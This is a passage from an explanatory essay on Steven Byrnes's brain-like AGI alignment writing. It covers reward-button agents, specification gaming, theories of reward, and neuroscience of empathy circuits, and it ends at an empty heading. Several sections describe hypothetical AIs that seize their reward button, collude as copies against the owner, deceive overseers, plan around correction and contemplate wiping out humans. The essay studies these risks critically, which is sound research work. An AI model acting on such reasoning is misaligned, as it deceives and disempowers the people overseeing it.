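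Neither program schemed against anyone. The boat example shows that an agent can disregard whatever its reward leaves out, but not whether a more capable agent would hide its intentions.

### An agent that wants its button pressed

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a brain-like AGI whose reward function is connected to a button on its owner's wall. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan that people will be tempted to try. The owner lets the agent learn about the world, turns off its other drives, and then presses the button a few times while the agent watches on a video feed. Each press comes just before the reward, so the agent comes to want presses, much as a person gets hooked on a drug. Byrnes doesn't think this would take millions of repetitions, since someone who has eaten one delicious restaurant meal can work out how to get another.

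While the agent is weak, the arrangement works. She gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns that into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, she will wait a year before pressing the button so that lawyers and accountants can look for crimes. If the agent can't steal the button or fool her for that long, its best plan is to do what she asks.

As the agent gets better at persuasion, it becomes unreliable on tasks whose results she can't check. If she asks for a plan to make future AGIs safe, the agent wants to produce a plan she will like, whether or not the plan would work. She could have a second copy criticize the plan and reward whichever copy was more convincing. But both copies would gain by taking control of the buttons, so they have a reason to cooperate against her.

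Eventually the agent is able to take the button, and its behaviour changes even though it still wants what it always wanted. Suppose it values every press equally. It expects $n$ presses from honest work, $N$ presses if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. If a takeover would succeed with probability $p$, the agent prefers to try when

$$pN > n$$

If honest work would bring 100 presses and a takeover a million, any chance better than 1 in 10,000 is enough.

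The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to change this arithmetic in *Superintelligence* (2014). The owner would hand out secret codes, the first of which would give the agent 99 percent of all the value it could ever have. If honest work has a 99 percent chance of earning that code, it is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. A rebellion with a 2 percent risk of leaving the agent with nothing is worth at most 0.98, so the agent cooperates. But the margin is tiny, and Bostrom noted that the agent might not trust its owner to deliver. Byrnes adds that developers can't simply install a precise set of preferences like this one. He thinks secret codes would be only slightly better than a button on a wall.

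Byrnes doesn't claim to know what the agent would do once it had power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to do it. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans, who might otherwise interfere.

A reader doubted that the agent would still want button presses by then. Human addicts often want to quit or find a better drug, and a much smarter agent might come to want something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have competing drives, which the owner in his example has turned off. An agent that became interested in other red buttons would press them, get no reward and lose interest. This would correct mistakes the agent can learn from, but it wouldn't help if the agent rewrote its own code first.

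### The dispute over "The Era of Experience"

In April 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of human data. Their rewards would come from things that can be measured. If a user wanted to get fitter, a neural network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and her feedback would adjust the combination over time. Silver said on a podcast that a system making paperclips could notice that it was distressing people and change course before it paved over the world, but he also said he didn't want to claim to have the answers.

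In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agreed with much of the original paper's technical forecast but rejected its safety plan. He argued that the fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill her if she didn't exercise. If her satisfaction counts towards the reward, it could force her to say she is satisfied. Adjusting the combination of reward signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something like this, so he called the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

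For now, programmers can fix such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again, as they could with the boat. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Sutton asked in a talk why people already worry about AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes replied that Sutton's own chapter reasons about what such AIs will be able to do, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way.

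One more hopeful reader argued that companies might have to solve specification gaming before they could build anything very powerful, because an agent that games its reward would also write scientific papers that look good but are wrong. Byrnes answered that companies could withhold the reward until they were sure the result was good. This would be enough for a product whose success can be measured by the money it makes, but not for alignment research, where experts still disagree about which plans would work. If people could reliably check alignment research too, Byrnes's case would be weaker.

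### Could an agent keep some scruples?

Byrnes calls planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn the innocent idea that it is good if the human is happy into a drive to make that happiness as likely as possible, perhaps by drugging the human. But besides consequentialist preferences, such as wanting the world to contain more happy people in fifty years, an agent could also have preferences about how it acts, such as wanting to be honest in this conversation. Byrnes expects any ASI to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting ambitious things to happen is the best way to achieve them. An ASI with only consequentialist preferences would be much more dangerous than one that had other kinds too.

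*Foom & Doom 2* considers three ways this might happen. One is competition between AIs, if pure consequentialists outcompete the others. Byrnes doubts this because he expects a single AI to take control. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, and Byrnes is confident that the equivalent of a million very fast von Neumanns could stop any rival AI from appearing. His argument depends on this forecast and would be weaker if many AIs competed for decades.

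Training could also produce pure consequentialists, since it favours agents that get a lot of reward, and the ones that pursue it single-mindedly may get the most. Byrnes calls this problem "real and scary" for behaviourist reward functions. He hopes to avoid it with a reward function that also responds to the agent's thoughts, as he believes the human one does.

Finally, an agent might reflect on its own preferences until the consequentialist ones overrode the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, though he isn't certain. He objects to the picture of an AI that grudgingly follows rules while searching for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one.

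An unconvinced commenter argued that an AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same, but an AI that objects to committing murder itself may not pass that objection on. The commenter compared the objection to disgust at picking up insects. A person who feels this disgust may be happy to let somebody else pick them up, and might give up the disgust if it got in the way. Byrnes replied that he would still be a bad friend if he built a robot to murder his friend, so a sense of responsibility might extend to successors.

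He also suggested that an AI could want some feature of the world to last without interruption. An AI that only wanted a man to end up with power might imprison him somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to him later. Wanting him to keep his power throughout would rule out that kind of takeover. The commenter agreed that such a goal could survive self-modification, but still called it consequentialist.

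Byrnes returns to the question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He worries that an AI that respected social norms but also wanted everyone to feel bliss might change the norms little by little until they allowed what it wanted. He answers that an AI that really cared about the norms would notice this pattern and disapprove. He now thinks the problem is solvable in principle if programmers balance the preferences correctly, though he doesn't know what the right balance is. Humans show that mixed preferences can last a lifetime, but no human has been able to rewrite their own mind.

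### When to stop changing an agent's desires

Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only your world model, while trying a new hobby and loving it also changes your desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this changing of desires "sculpting" and argues that both too much and too little of it are dangerous.

Each update tends to bring the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including the parts that the programmers got wrong. If human approval is part of the reward, then after enough updates the agent might kidnap people's families to make them approve. Programmers could try to prevent this by stopping the updates once the agent seemed to want the right things. But Byrnes expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it. Stopping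 early would then leave the agent with a desire to avoid getting caught rather than a desire to be honest.

An under-sculpted agent can also learn things that undermine the concepts that define its desires. Suppose programmers find an agent's concept of human flourishing, make the agent strongly desire it, and then freeze the agent's desires. The concept loosely combines things that usually go together, such as health, freedom and happiness. Later the agent thinks of a technology that would provide some of these at the expense of the others. A person would keep thinking and consulting their feelings until they formed a view, but the agent has no human feelings to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

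Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we are really asking whether we approve of it, so it seems that we can apply the concept to any case. Writers disagree about how badly things would go. Some expect human extinction, and others expect an AI that makes philosophical mistakes but still leaves a fairly good future. Byrnes leans towards the first group, though he admits this is "a vibe".

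In 2026 he tentatively decided that developers who have to choose should mostly keep the updates going, because that is what happens in people. He also stopped associating paused updates with kindness, and now thinks that pausing them produces things like phobias unless the reward function targets the right thing from the start.

### Turner and Pope on what reward does

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent won't necessarily want reward. Reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, and so shapes the agent as a chisel shapes stone. In his own button example, a person presses the button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the AI's thoughts about rubbish and bins. When the AI later realizes that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to, because nobody has ever rewarded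 it for thinking about the button.

Turner had worked on mathematical proofs that certain agents tend to seek power. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had spent thousands of hours on misdirected work because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

Byrnes can accept most of this. He too thinks that an agent acts on its learned values, and his agent wants button presses only because its owner made them conspicuous. In another version, the owner hides the button, pauses the agent after it sends an e-mail, and scores the e-mail before restarting it. Sending a good e-mail then simply feels satisfying, and the agent is much more like Turner's. Byrnes still expects it to want a copy of itself on the internet, where it could gain power. He and Turner differ more over what happens as learning continues. Byrnes thinks that further updates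 move an agent's values towards what the reward function actually rewards. Turner has suggested that an agent that acquires good values early could become smart enough to protect them. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, but thinks it would be hard to predict which values the agent would have by then.

Quintin Pope thinks good values are fairly easy to produce. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), he and Nora Belrose pointed out that the brain's reward system uses simple learning rules, yet reliably gives almost everyone motives such as empathy. They concluded that similarly simple reward functions could align AIs of at least human-level ability.

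Byrnes agrees that the relevant code is probably short. But squirrels and sociopaths have reward functions too, so a short reward function won't necessarily make an agent care about people. Someone still has to find one that does. Pope's argument is a good reason to expect that someone eventually will, but finding it in time may depend on whether programmers can test candidate reward functions on agents too weak to deceive them.

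## Reverse-engineering human social instincts, 2022 to 2026

The human brain is the obvious place to look for a reward function that makes an agent care about people, and Byrnes has been trying to work out what its social circuits compute. He wants an answer that can be written as pseudocode and fits everyday experience, evolution and neuroscience.

### How could a gene recognize a sad friend?

The patterns that the cortex learns have no labels, so the genome can't specify in advance which one will mean that a friend is sad or that Alice got two cookies. The layout of the cortex helps a little, since some regions deal with sounds and others with sights. But you react differently if Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute than if Jun tells you that Fang does, even though both pieces of gossip involve the same kinds of data.

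Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) set out the problem but only suggested what kind of algorithm might solve it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised 2026) gives a fuller answer. Byrnes is very confident about the puzzle and the first steps of the answer, but he calls the circuits he proposes for particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

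### From a face detector to an echo of a feeling

The answer begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Byrnes infers that nearly all animals have such detectors, because nearly all behave differently towards their own species. He proposes that they trigger a "social attention reflex", which turns the eyes and thoughts towards the other person and, for a fraction of a second, draws attention away from one's own body.

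Learned predictors can also trigger the reflex when you think about a person who isn't there, much as such a predictor made the golfer flinch at a shout.

Another predictor learns to recognize your own feelings. The cortex sorts signals from inside the body into concepts such as pain and pleasure, but these concepts have no labels either. The Steering Subsystem does have a signal for pain, and the predictor compares that signal with activity in the cortex to find the patterns that go with being in pain. Byrnes calls this predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of the body's internal state). He compares it to a linear probe, a simple detector that AI researchers train to find a concept inside a neural network.

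Your concept of pain is also linked to other things you have learned about, such as yelps, limps and bandages. Normally it has to match what your body is feeling. When the reflex draws your attention away from your body, the concept can match the rest of the scene, which is now about somebody else. If your friend Zoe looks hurt, the concept becomes weakly active and the predictor responds to it. Since the reflex is active then, the Steering Subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.

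This echo of her feeling is much briefer and simpler than what people usually call empathy, and it doesn't require you to imagine being Zoe. The mechanism also can't convey what she is seeing or thinking to the Steering Subsystem, because a circuit with no representation of saxophones can't use the information that she is looking at one.

With ordinary learning, the echo would soon disappear. Suppose the sight of Zoe in pain makes your predictor output 4, while your own pain is 0. If each error halves the output, it falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, as the predictor learns that Zoe's pain doesn't hurt you. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. Its learning rate would then be zero during the echo, so it would output 4 the next time too.

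### A friend stubs her toe

The next part of the model, which Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit, turns the echo into a reward. He gives no formula, but a simplified version would be

$$R = g \times a \times f \times p$$

Here $p$ is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The arousal $a$ is a brief jolt of alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. The gate $g$ is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise.

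Suppose Zoe walks past your sofa, stubs her toe on a table leg and yelps. Your brainstem detects the voice, and you look up. Your cortex works out what has happened, and because you have stubbed your own toe before, your concept of pain becomes active. Let $p$ be −6, $a$ be 0.5 and $f$ be 0.8. The reward is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (−6), or −2.4, so you feel bad. If you expect fetching ice to raise $p$ to −1, the expected reward rises to −0.4, and the idea becomes attractive.

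If Zoe is also your boss, more is at stake, and an $a$ of 1 doubles the reward to −4.8. If she is an enemy with an $f$ of −0.8, the original reward becomes +2.4, so you enjoy the yelp and don't want to fetch ice. In both cases you correctly recognize that she is in pain.

The formula leaves some things out. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. He also suspects that friend and enemy are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the groups for hunger and fullness, so switching between them could change behaviour in kind as well as degree.

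He is vague about what sets $f$, but suggests that people who bring us good things come to seem like friends. USC Dornsife describes an experiment consistent with this. Researchers linked a person's happiness to rewards for volunteers. The volunteers came to care more about that person, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped.

A reader asked why people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that $f$ depends on which aspect of someone we are thinking about and can flip within a second or two. For example, he thinks it flips halfway through a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan's killings and then admits that he was a talented leader. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute because nobody can measure $f$ from one moment to the next.

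### Four kinds of reward

In 2025 Byrnes divided the circuit's output according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you:

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

All four come from the same circuit. If Zoe catches your eye or says "hey", your social attention reflex occurs when she is almost certainly thinking about you. If she seems pleased at such moments, you get a reward, and you learn to want her to be pleased with you. Byrnes had once assumed that the wish to be liked needed its own drive.

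**Sympathy reward** makes people want their friends to be happy and not to suffer. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) also gives it a large part in moral reasoning, because it is partly why a principle such as preventing suffering feels right. But people can also avoid the bad feeling that someone's suffering causes them by ignoring the sufferer, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, an enemy or not really a person. Byrnes uses this to explain dehumanization and the compassion fatigue that makes people leave jobs with traumatized patients. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and explains it partly by approval reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate.

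Sympathy reward can also respond to things that don't need help, such as a teddy bear. Byrnes thinks that if it were our only social motive, we'd be tempted to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks.

**Approval reward** makes people want their friends and the people they admire to feel good about them. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because the older teenagers' approval matters more to them. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

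Imagining someone's approval produces a faint version of the reward of receiving it. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks this is what we call pride. After someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, and he believes he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. The habit also affects which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire walkers and laugh at readers will tend to see going for a walk as what they really want and reading in bed as a lapse.

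Approval reward can discourage people from breaking norms even when nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing it can't get out. But he expects the effect to be weak and thinks it may fade.

One reader argued that approval can explain why people follow norms but not why they began to punish those who break them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take it as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters who have to share a dinner. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi, so Alice gets angry at Beth for making her evening worse. Everyone learns from conflicts like this that anger at someone signals dislike of what they are doing. A person can then show that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes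 could explain why the quarrel makes Beth seem like an enemy.

Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces both sympathy and approval reward. He thinks some people are kind but indifferent to status, and others the reverse, because the circuit is active in different situations for different people. On this account, someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked. He also suggests that sociopaths have such low arousal that all the circuit's rewards are weak, while drives that don't depend on it, such as hunger, are normal.

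### Mice that miss company

The hypothalamus contains circuits for social needs. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported experiments on mice that had spent several days alone. When reunited with other mice, they socialized more than usual, much as hungry animals eat more when given food. The researchers found one group of neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus that was active during isolation, and another that became active at the reunion. Activating the first group made mice seek company, and activating the second reduced their interest in it. Mice separated by a perforated barrier could see, hear and smell each other but not touch, and they still behaved as if they had been isolated.

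The two connected groups resemble Byrnes's guess at the arrangement for friend and enemy. But they control how much company a mouse wants, not whether it cares how other mice feel. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit.

### Rats that open the door

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 whose tube was empty or held a toy. Rats that had learned kept opening the door even when the cagemate was released into a separate space. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that a desire for company could explain the rescues without any empathy.

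Bartal's group also found in 2014 that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a strain they had never met. After living with one rat of the other strain for two weeks, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped that strain and not their own. This is good evidence that whom a rat will help depends on experience, which Byrnes's model requires. In another study, rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened a tube containing chocolate, as one would expect if helping depends on arousal.

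None of this shows that the rats helped because they felt an echo of the other rat's feelings. Byrnes points out that a happy rat might make a squeak that other rats find innately rewarding. He also knows of no evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they dislike, so in rodents the circuit might produce only compassion.

### Neurons for one's own pain and another's

The best evidence for the echo comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of each half of the brain that is active when people are in pain. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues recorded single neurons in this area in rats. Each rat had its skin heated with a laser, watched another rat receive electric shocks to the feet, and heard a sound it had learned to fear. Some neurons responded both to the rat's own pain and to the other rat's shocks, and most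 of these did not respond to the sound. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the neurons' activity could also estimate the strength of the rat's own pain. When the researchers silenced the area, rats froze less when another rat was shocked but just as much when they heard the sound.

Keysers and Gazzola also helped show in 2011 that rats freeze when another rat is shocked mainly if they have been shocked themselves. This fits the idea that the brain learns to recognize others' pain from its own experience of pain. In 2021 Monique Smith, Naoyuki Asada and Robert Malenka found that mice became more sensitive to pain after spending an hour with a mouse in pain. The effect depended on connections from the anterior cingulate to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Byrnes had named both areas as possible locations for his predictors.

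The change of sign has some support in humans. Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) scanned 32 volunteers while they watched painful shocks being given to people who had just played fairly with them in a game or cheated them. In men, pain-related brain areas responded less when a cheat was shocked than when a fair player was, and reward-related areas responded more, especially in men who said they wanted revenge. Women didn't show the same reversal.

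There is evidence that animals represent their own pain and others' pain in similar ways, and that attitudes change the response. But there is no direct evidence for the particular mechanisms Byrnes proposes, including the social attention reflex, the gate, and the signal that draws attention away from the body. Byrnes says the friend and enemy neurons are "not yet known to science", and he can't say whether the interoceptive concept finder is in the cingulate, the prefrontal cortex or somewhere else.

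Psychological experiments may not help much in testing Byrnes's theory. A reader proposed measuring the tiny movements of people's brows and cheeks while they thought about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. He has little doubt that his general approach is right, but others have few reasons to share his confidence when the theory can explain so many outcomes.

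### Mirror neurons and empathy by default

A better-known explanation of empathy uses mirror neurons. In 1996 Vittorio Gallese, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma reported on 532 neurons in an area of macaque cortex that helps control hand and mouth movements. Of these, 92 fired both when a monkey performed an action, such as grasping, and when it saw someone else do so. Some researchers concluded that we understand other people by reproducing their actions, and perhaps their emotions, in our own brains.

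Critics such as Gregory Hickok doubt that these neurons make understanding possible. Cecilia Heyes argues that they acquire their properties through ordinary learning, such as from seeing our own hands as we grasp things. In 2007 she, Caroline Catmur and Vincent Walsh trained volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Before the training, seeing an index finger move made the muscles of the volunteers' own index finger more excitable. Afterwards, it had more effect on the muscles of the little finger.

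Byrnes's model also doesn't require innate mirroring. The thoughts "I'm juggling" and "you're juggling" both contain the concept of juggling, so some of the same neurons will be active for both. But this overlap doesn't explain why somebody else's pain should matter to you, or why an enemy's pain might please you.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a by-product of learning. In his account, a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will extend those predictions to similar situations involving other people, so it will feel some of their pain without any special circuit. Byrnes agrees that this would happen at first, but argues that the brain would go on to learn that another person's stubbed toe doesn't hurt it, and the feeling would fade.

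The rewards people get from others for being kind don't explain why the feeling persists. They explain why it is useful to behave kindly, which a sociopath can also learn, but not why people care about someone who can do nothing for them. Byrnes's objection is strong if the brain corrects such predictions as thoroughly as he thinks. His own solution depends on a pause in learning that nobody has observed in this setting.

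One of Byrnes's readers suggested instead that we have innate responses to facial expressions. Byrnes doubts that these are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The same reader objected that an echo loose enough to work for other people would let us cheat by telling ourselves that our friends are happy. Byrnes replied that people can't choose to believe this when they know it's false, though they sometimes manage it indirectly. He said he had another reason but didn't want to discuss those details of the brain's algorithms in public.

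### What a programmer would still need

The formula for $R$ would be easy to program, but the code that calculates its inputs would be much harder to write. Calculating $g$ would require detectors for people and a decision about whether an e-mail or a voice on the phone should count. Calculating $f$ and $a$ would require rules for who is a friend and how much is at stake, and Byrnes has only begun to describe those rules.

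The most difficult input may be $p$, because the AGI would have to use its own feelings to recognize people's feelings. An AGI with no counterpart of pain would have no concept of pain for its predictor to find. Byrnes has considered fixing $f$ so that everyone counts as a friend, which would remove spite. But he worries that leaving out any major human emotion could stop the AGI from recognizing it in people, so he thinks the AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

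The circuit is also one of many. Byrnes believes others exist for play, love, lust, loneliness, an interest in people and a wish to be feared. Asterisk's article adds social bonding, mimicry and signals that nobody has named yet. A programmer would need to know which of these a decent character depends on.

Progress in 2026 was mostly theoretical. In April, Byrnes replaced his earlier "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species) with the social attention reflex, which he describes as fast and involuntary. In May, he rewrote the steps that lead to the echo, removed what he called "muddled thinking", and introduced the interoceptive concept finder. He posted a third version of the preprint on 27 May. In July, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* contained an initial discussion of how an AGI might use such drives.

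Byrnes suggests that neuroscientists look for the real circuit by starting with a brainstem detector for faces, tracing where its signals go, and testing each destination. He hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain within years, and thinks a human one could come before AGI with enough money. A wiring diagram would show which cell groups could carry out the calculation. Researchers would still have to record from those cells and switch them on and off to learn what each group contributes to the reward.

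## Whether copied social instincts would make AGI trustworthy, 2022 to 2026

Even if neuroscientists traced these circuits and a programmer copied them into an AGI's reward function, it would be unclear whether anyone should trust the resulting AGI. Byrnes has been comparing this plan with its main rival since 2022, and gave his fullest assessment of it in July 2026.

### Two plans on one spectrum

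Byrnes calls the rival plan "controlled AGI" in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2022, revised 2026). Under this plan, the AGI's makers decide what it should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and build it to want that. They could, for example, give it a permanent desire for human flourishing. One doubt Byrnes raises in *Plan for mediocre alignment* is that they might pick the wrong pattern in the AGI's world model, such as one that represents a person saying the words "human flourishing".

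In the other plan, "social-instinct AGI", the makers copy the innate drives behind human compassion and morality, probably with some edits, and give the AGI suitable experiences from which to develop its own goals. They don't choose the goals and may not know exactly what they are, but they trust the AGI because they know where its goals came from.

In 2022 Byrnes recommended working on both plans. He has since concluded that they are points on a spectrum of how much the reward function keeps changing the AGI's desires. At one end, the makers plant a desire and protect it from change. At the other, the AGI's desires keep changing to match its reward function. Human social instincts are somewhere in between, because some of the predictors behind them learn only in certain situations. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of a predictor that recognizes other people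 and learns only when someone is physically present. This helps explain why people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends.

By December 2025, Byrnes disliked the whole spectrum. He thought a planted desire would have to keep its meaning through everything the AGI later learned, and would give the AGI a kind of motivation no agent has ever had. He was less pessimistic about social instincts, but had serious doubts about them too.

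### The argument from kind people

Kind people exist in nature, but controlled AGIs do not. Byrnes argues that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds.

The difficulty is knowing how human-like an AGI needs to be. If it were within the normal human range in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people, but Byrnes is almost certain that it won't be. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it could have ten times as many neurons as a human brain. Neuroscientists may also have worked out only the 20 percent of the circuitry that produces 80 percent of human social behaviour. Its makers would therefore need to understand how each drive combines with experience to produce a moral outlook, and Byrnes says nobody has yet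 written the textbook on that. He doesn't expect intelligence to make up for mistakes in the drives. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Noether was, as far as he can tell, a good person, and Shockley campaigned for eugenics.

The argument also considers only the cases where human social drives make people kind. The same drives lead people to humiliate rivals and massacre their neighbours. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues review evidence that hostile emotions can make people see other groups as less than human. Sympathy is a poor defence against this, since people can avoid its discomfort by withholding it. Whom people sympathise with also depends on those around them. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them because their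 friends do, and someone else may stop because their friends don't. The reader who told Byrnes that hardly anyone used to object to slavery pointed out that many of those people saw slaves suffer every day. An AGI with a faithful copy of human drives might likewise come to care about us, or it might feel about us as most people feel about bacteria.

A few people have very little compassion for anyone. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of the general population are psychopaths, or 1.2 percent when measured with the standard clinical checklist. Byrnes is interested in antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders because whatever makes most people nice to their friends and family isn't working normally in people who have them. If evolved social instincts fail in about one person in a hundred, a programmer's first approximate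 copy of them will probably fail more often.

### What power does to people

An AGI could become far more powerful than anyone around it, and people with unchecked power often behave badly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates this with himself in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that approval reward keeps people honest mainly because others might catch them lying. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would detect, so it might have no reason to picture being caught. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it.

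Experiments provide only modest support for the idea that power corrupts. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked volunteers to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their forehead. Of those who had written about having power, 33 percent drew an E that looked backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to consider how others see things. But Charles Ebersole and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the test in 2016 with well over 2,000 people at 20 universities.

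Writing about power is also different from having it. Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues (2015) ran a game with 478 people in which leaders decided how much real money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves at a cost to the group, and they did so more often if they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In a second experiment, with 240 people, power again made leaders greedier. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This is a problem for a plan that relies on copying honest people. However, both experiments came from the same team, and we can't infer much about years of absolute power from a short game with small sums.

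Byrnes's optimist replies that people are honest partly out of pride. Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, but he is comfortable disagreeing in public with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about avoiding blame. People can also care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years, as a leader who stayed "pretty sane and humble". The example is debatable because Lee's government held political opponents without trial.

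Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported some evidence for the optimist in 2012. After recalling a time when they had power, people who cared a lot about being moral became less selfish in a game, and people who cared less became more selfish. But the researchers used the same kind of writing exercise as Galinsky's group, so the result may not be reliable.

### Pride in telling the truth

Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. Suppose Bob is proud of how much he knows about wine. He may have started learning about it because his friends admire wine experts. Or he may have loved the taste, come to admire others who shared his enthusiasm, and then become proud of being like them.

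Developers who relied on an AGI's desire for admiration could choose whose approval it wanted, such as an engineer named Hugh's. But Byrnes expects such an AGI to learn to seem honest to Hugh, and to lie to him when lying won more approval.

He therefore prefers to start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in telling people the truth. He calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and discuss the options with people. This is his favourite plan, though he says, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He admits that his account of how curiosity would lead to honesty looks convoluted. His main evidence for it is his own temperament, although plenty of curious people tell lies.

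### Copies, speed and self-modification

In December 2025 Byrnes said his biggest concern about this plan was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where no one has too much power. These conditions might have to last for as long as the agent runs, and he doubts that anyone can arrange this for an AGI.

People restrain one another partly because they have different characters and interests. A million copies of one AGI would start with the same character, so if one of them could justify seizing power, the others probably could too. They might also seek approval from one another and lose interest in ours. Programmers could try to prevent this with software that recognizes particular people, so that the AGI would admire only those people. But Byrnes expects competition to create pressure to replace "joyous, generous"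 AGIs with selfish ones, and in software this might take only a few changes to the reward function.

Speed could isolate an AGI even in a friendly community. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips operate about 10 million times as fast as neurons. If programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many calculations in parallel, the AGI would still think 1,000 times as fast as a person. He warns that the real figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, waiting a minute for someone's reply would feel like 17 hours, and a weekly meeting would feel as if it happened once every 19 years. If staying proud of being honest requires regularly meeting people who might catch a lie, such an AGI would have very few of those meetings. Its owners could slow it down, but they would then fall behind competitors who didn't.

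An AGI that could modify itself would have new ways to escape unpleasant feelings. Humans who can't bear someone's suffering may look away, but an AGI might reduce its own compassion, though its pride in being compassionate would be a reason not to. Byrnes thinks any of his plans that worked at all would also survive self-modification, but says he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

### How much upbringing matters

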